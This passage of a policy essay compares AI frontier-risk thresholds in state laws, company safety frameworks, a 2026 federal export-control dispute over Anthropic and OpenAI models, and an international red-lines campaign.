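California's definition also fits some kinds of misuse better than others. It covers a model that gives expert-level help with making or releasing a biological weapon, but it covers a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". A criminal gang that directed a model step by step through a $2 billion attack might therefore fall outside the definition, even though most people imagine AI-assisted hacking this way. The law also excludes information that is publicly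 available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. In effect, it compares the information a model provides with a baseline of what people could find without AI.

California's compute threshold may leave out more models than the state intended. If Sam McCandlish's figure for the Claude models of 2026 includes training after the first stage, which the law also counts, most of those models are not "frontier models" in California. They would still be above the European threshold if they took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

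New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. The original threshold was imprecise, since a court would have had to decide what "unreasonable" meant, but it would have applied to every large developer regardless of the developer's own policy.

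Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). An auditor could check that Google had prepared a safety argument for a model past its cyber threshold, but could not easily judge whether Google was right to call the remaining risk "acceptable". Anthropic already plans a yearly outside review of whether it follows its voluntary policy, but that review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes". Auditors may be unable to go further without a shared standard to judge developers against.

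### Holding a company to its own words

SB 53 requires large developers to publish their thresholds and comply with their own frameworks, with a fine of up to $1 million for each violation. It does not set a threshold that all developers must follow.

Two developers might each release a model to everyone, though both models complete a simulated attack in 3 out of 10 attempts. The first developer had promised to allow only vetted customers to use any model that completed the attack even once, so it has broken its own rule and could face a fine. The second had written only that it "may consider additional measures" if a model poses severe risks, so it has broken no rule. A developer's lawyer would therefore advise against precise promises.

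The law gives some reasons to be more careful than that. A developer may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and customers and journalists can compare what the companies publish. But Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as violating a framework, and vague wording makes this harder to settle. The fine is also small, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company with the fullest duties. The European Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

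Companies can also keep their stronger promises out of the enforceable document. OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its document for complying with SB 53. In the section on mitigations, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high, but doesn't repeat its promise in the *Preparedness Framework* to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older document the foundation of its approach. Anthropic similarly separates its voluntary policy from its compliance documents. Companies may have an innocent reason for this, since they can try out ambitious rules more freely when a mistake won't lead to a fine, but it leaves the attorney general enforcing weaker promises than the ones the public reads in the voluntary policies.

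A developer can also change its framework. California requires it to publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days, but the change doesn't need the state's approval. On its face, this would let a company loosen a threshold, release a model the following week and publish its reasons later. The rule is still better than none, because unexplained revisions were one of the faults Stelling and colleagues found.

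One reason to leave the cut-off out of the statute is that it may soon need amending. If California had written a cut-off of 60% on Cybench into its law in 2025, for example, the legislature would already have had to change it. A legislature could avoid this by giving an agency the power to set and update a common minimum, but none of the three states has done so. Anthropic itself writes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which arguments are good enough.

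### Mythos Preview: restraint without a threshold

In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to offer Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of the model's hacking ability. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so they could find and fix flaws in their own software.

Anthropic chose to hold a model back when no written commitment required it to. Neither of the two versions of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in April added a cyber threshold.

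The restriction needed little agreement from anyone else, because Anthropic bore most of the burden. Sceptics still suspected that the company was exaggerating the danger, and a published test might have answered them. If the threshold had been a first completion of The Last Ones, for example, the model would have crossed it and everyone could have seen why. But OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed The Last Ones that month. A threshold that triggered "enhanced safeguards" would have applied to both models without settling whether to require an identity check or release them to the public with filters. Anthropic chose an identity check in April and public release with filters in June, when it released Fable 5.

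A more useful rule would have limited access to vetted customers until the filters passed a stated test. Anthropic did roughly this. If the rule had been published in advance, excluded defenders would have known what they were waiting for, and Anthropic and the government would have had something to check in June.

### The June order

The United States has no federal law that sets such a test. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, lists proposals from early June 2026: a White House executive order on 1 June, a blueprint from OpenAI the next day, and a bipartisan draft bill from two members of Congress. The executive order proposed a voluntary arrangement for the government to examine top models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Eleven days later, the Commerce Department used export controls against Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

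The rules that companies and states had already written would not have settled that dispute. OpenAI's High threshold would have required safeguards that sufficiently minimised the risk, but the two sides disagreed about whether Anthropic's safeguards did so. Google's method would have favoured Anthropic, because other public models could write the same exploit code. SB 53 might have required an incident report, but it doesn't require a developer to withdraw a model. A limit on what the model could do would not have addressed the government's worry about who was using it.

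A threshold for the safeguards would have had a better chance. Suppose both sides had agreed in May to give a skilled team three weeks to attack the filters. One universal bypass would have blocked the release, while a narrow one would have required a repair within ten days. Amazon's technique was narrow by Anthropic's account, so the model would probably have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier. Officials who thought the rule too lenient would have had to object before 9 June, when no customer yet depended on the model. Anthropic might then have faced a stricter rule and a later release, but it would have known the terms in advance.

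Applying the same rule to everyone would also have made the order easier to accept. Commerce acted against one company for a capability that, according to that company, several others were also selling. OpenAI, by contrast, limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first because the government asked it to. An October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the combined result as licensing in practice.

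The government has reasons to avoid a published threshold. It would give up some freedom to act on secret intelligence, and a developer could design a model to stay just below the threshold. Officials would also find it harder to order the withdrawal of a model that had passed the agreed test, which is the main attraction for the company and its customers. In November 2026 The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, that the administration was still withholding the details of its new arrangement.

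### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The Global Call for AI Red Lines (2025) is a campaign asking governments to agree by treaty on international red lines, with strong enforcement, by the end of 2026. The journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced it at the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people had signed, including ten Nobel laureates and some staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The organisers include the French centre CeSIA, where one of Anterola's co-authors works.

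The campaign addresses the gap in the state laws by calling for all advanced developers to be accountable to "shared thresholds". Jackson and colleagues trace the idea to the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable rather than manageable. But unlike landmines, many dangerous AI capabilities also have good uses.

The campaign's suggested limits partly avoid this problem. One would prohibit the *uncontrolled* release of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer could still release such an agent under adequate control, so the limit is a threshold with required safeguards, not a strict red line. Governments would have to agree on what counts as control, a decision California and the EU have left to each developer.

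The American government rejected the general approach two days after the announcement, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States opposed efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Other governments have been more willing to talk. The UN had agreed the month before to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, but neither has the power to set limits. As of early December 2026, less than four weeks before the campaign's deadline, governments had not reached an agreement.
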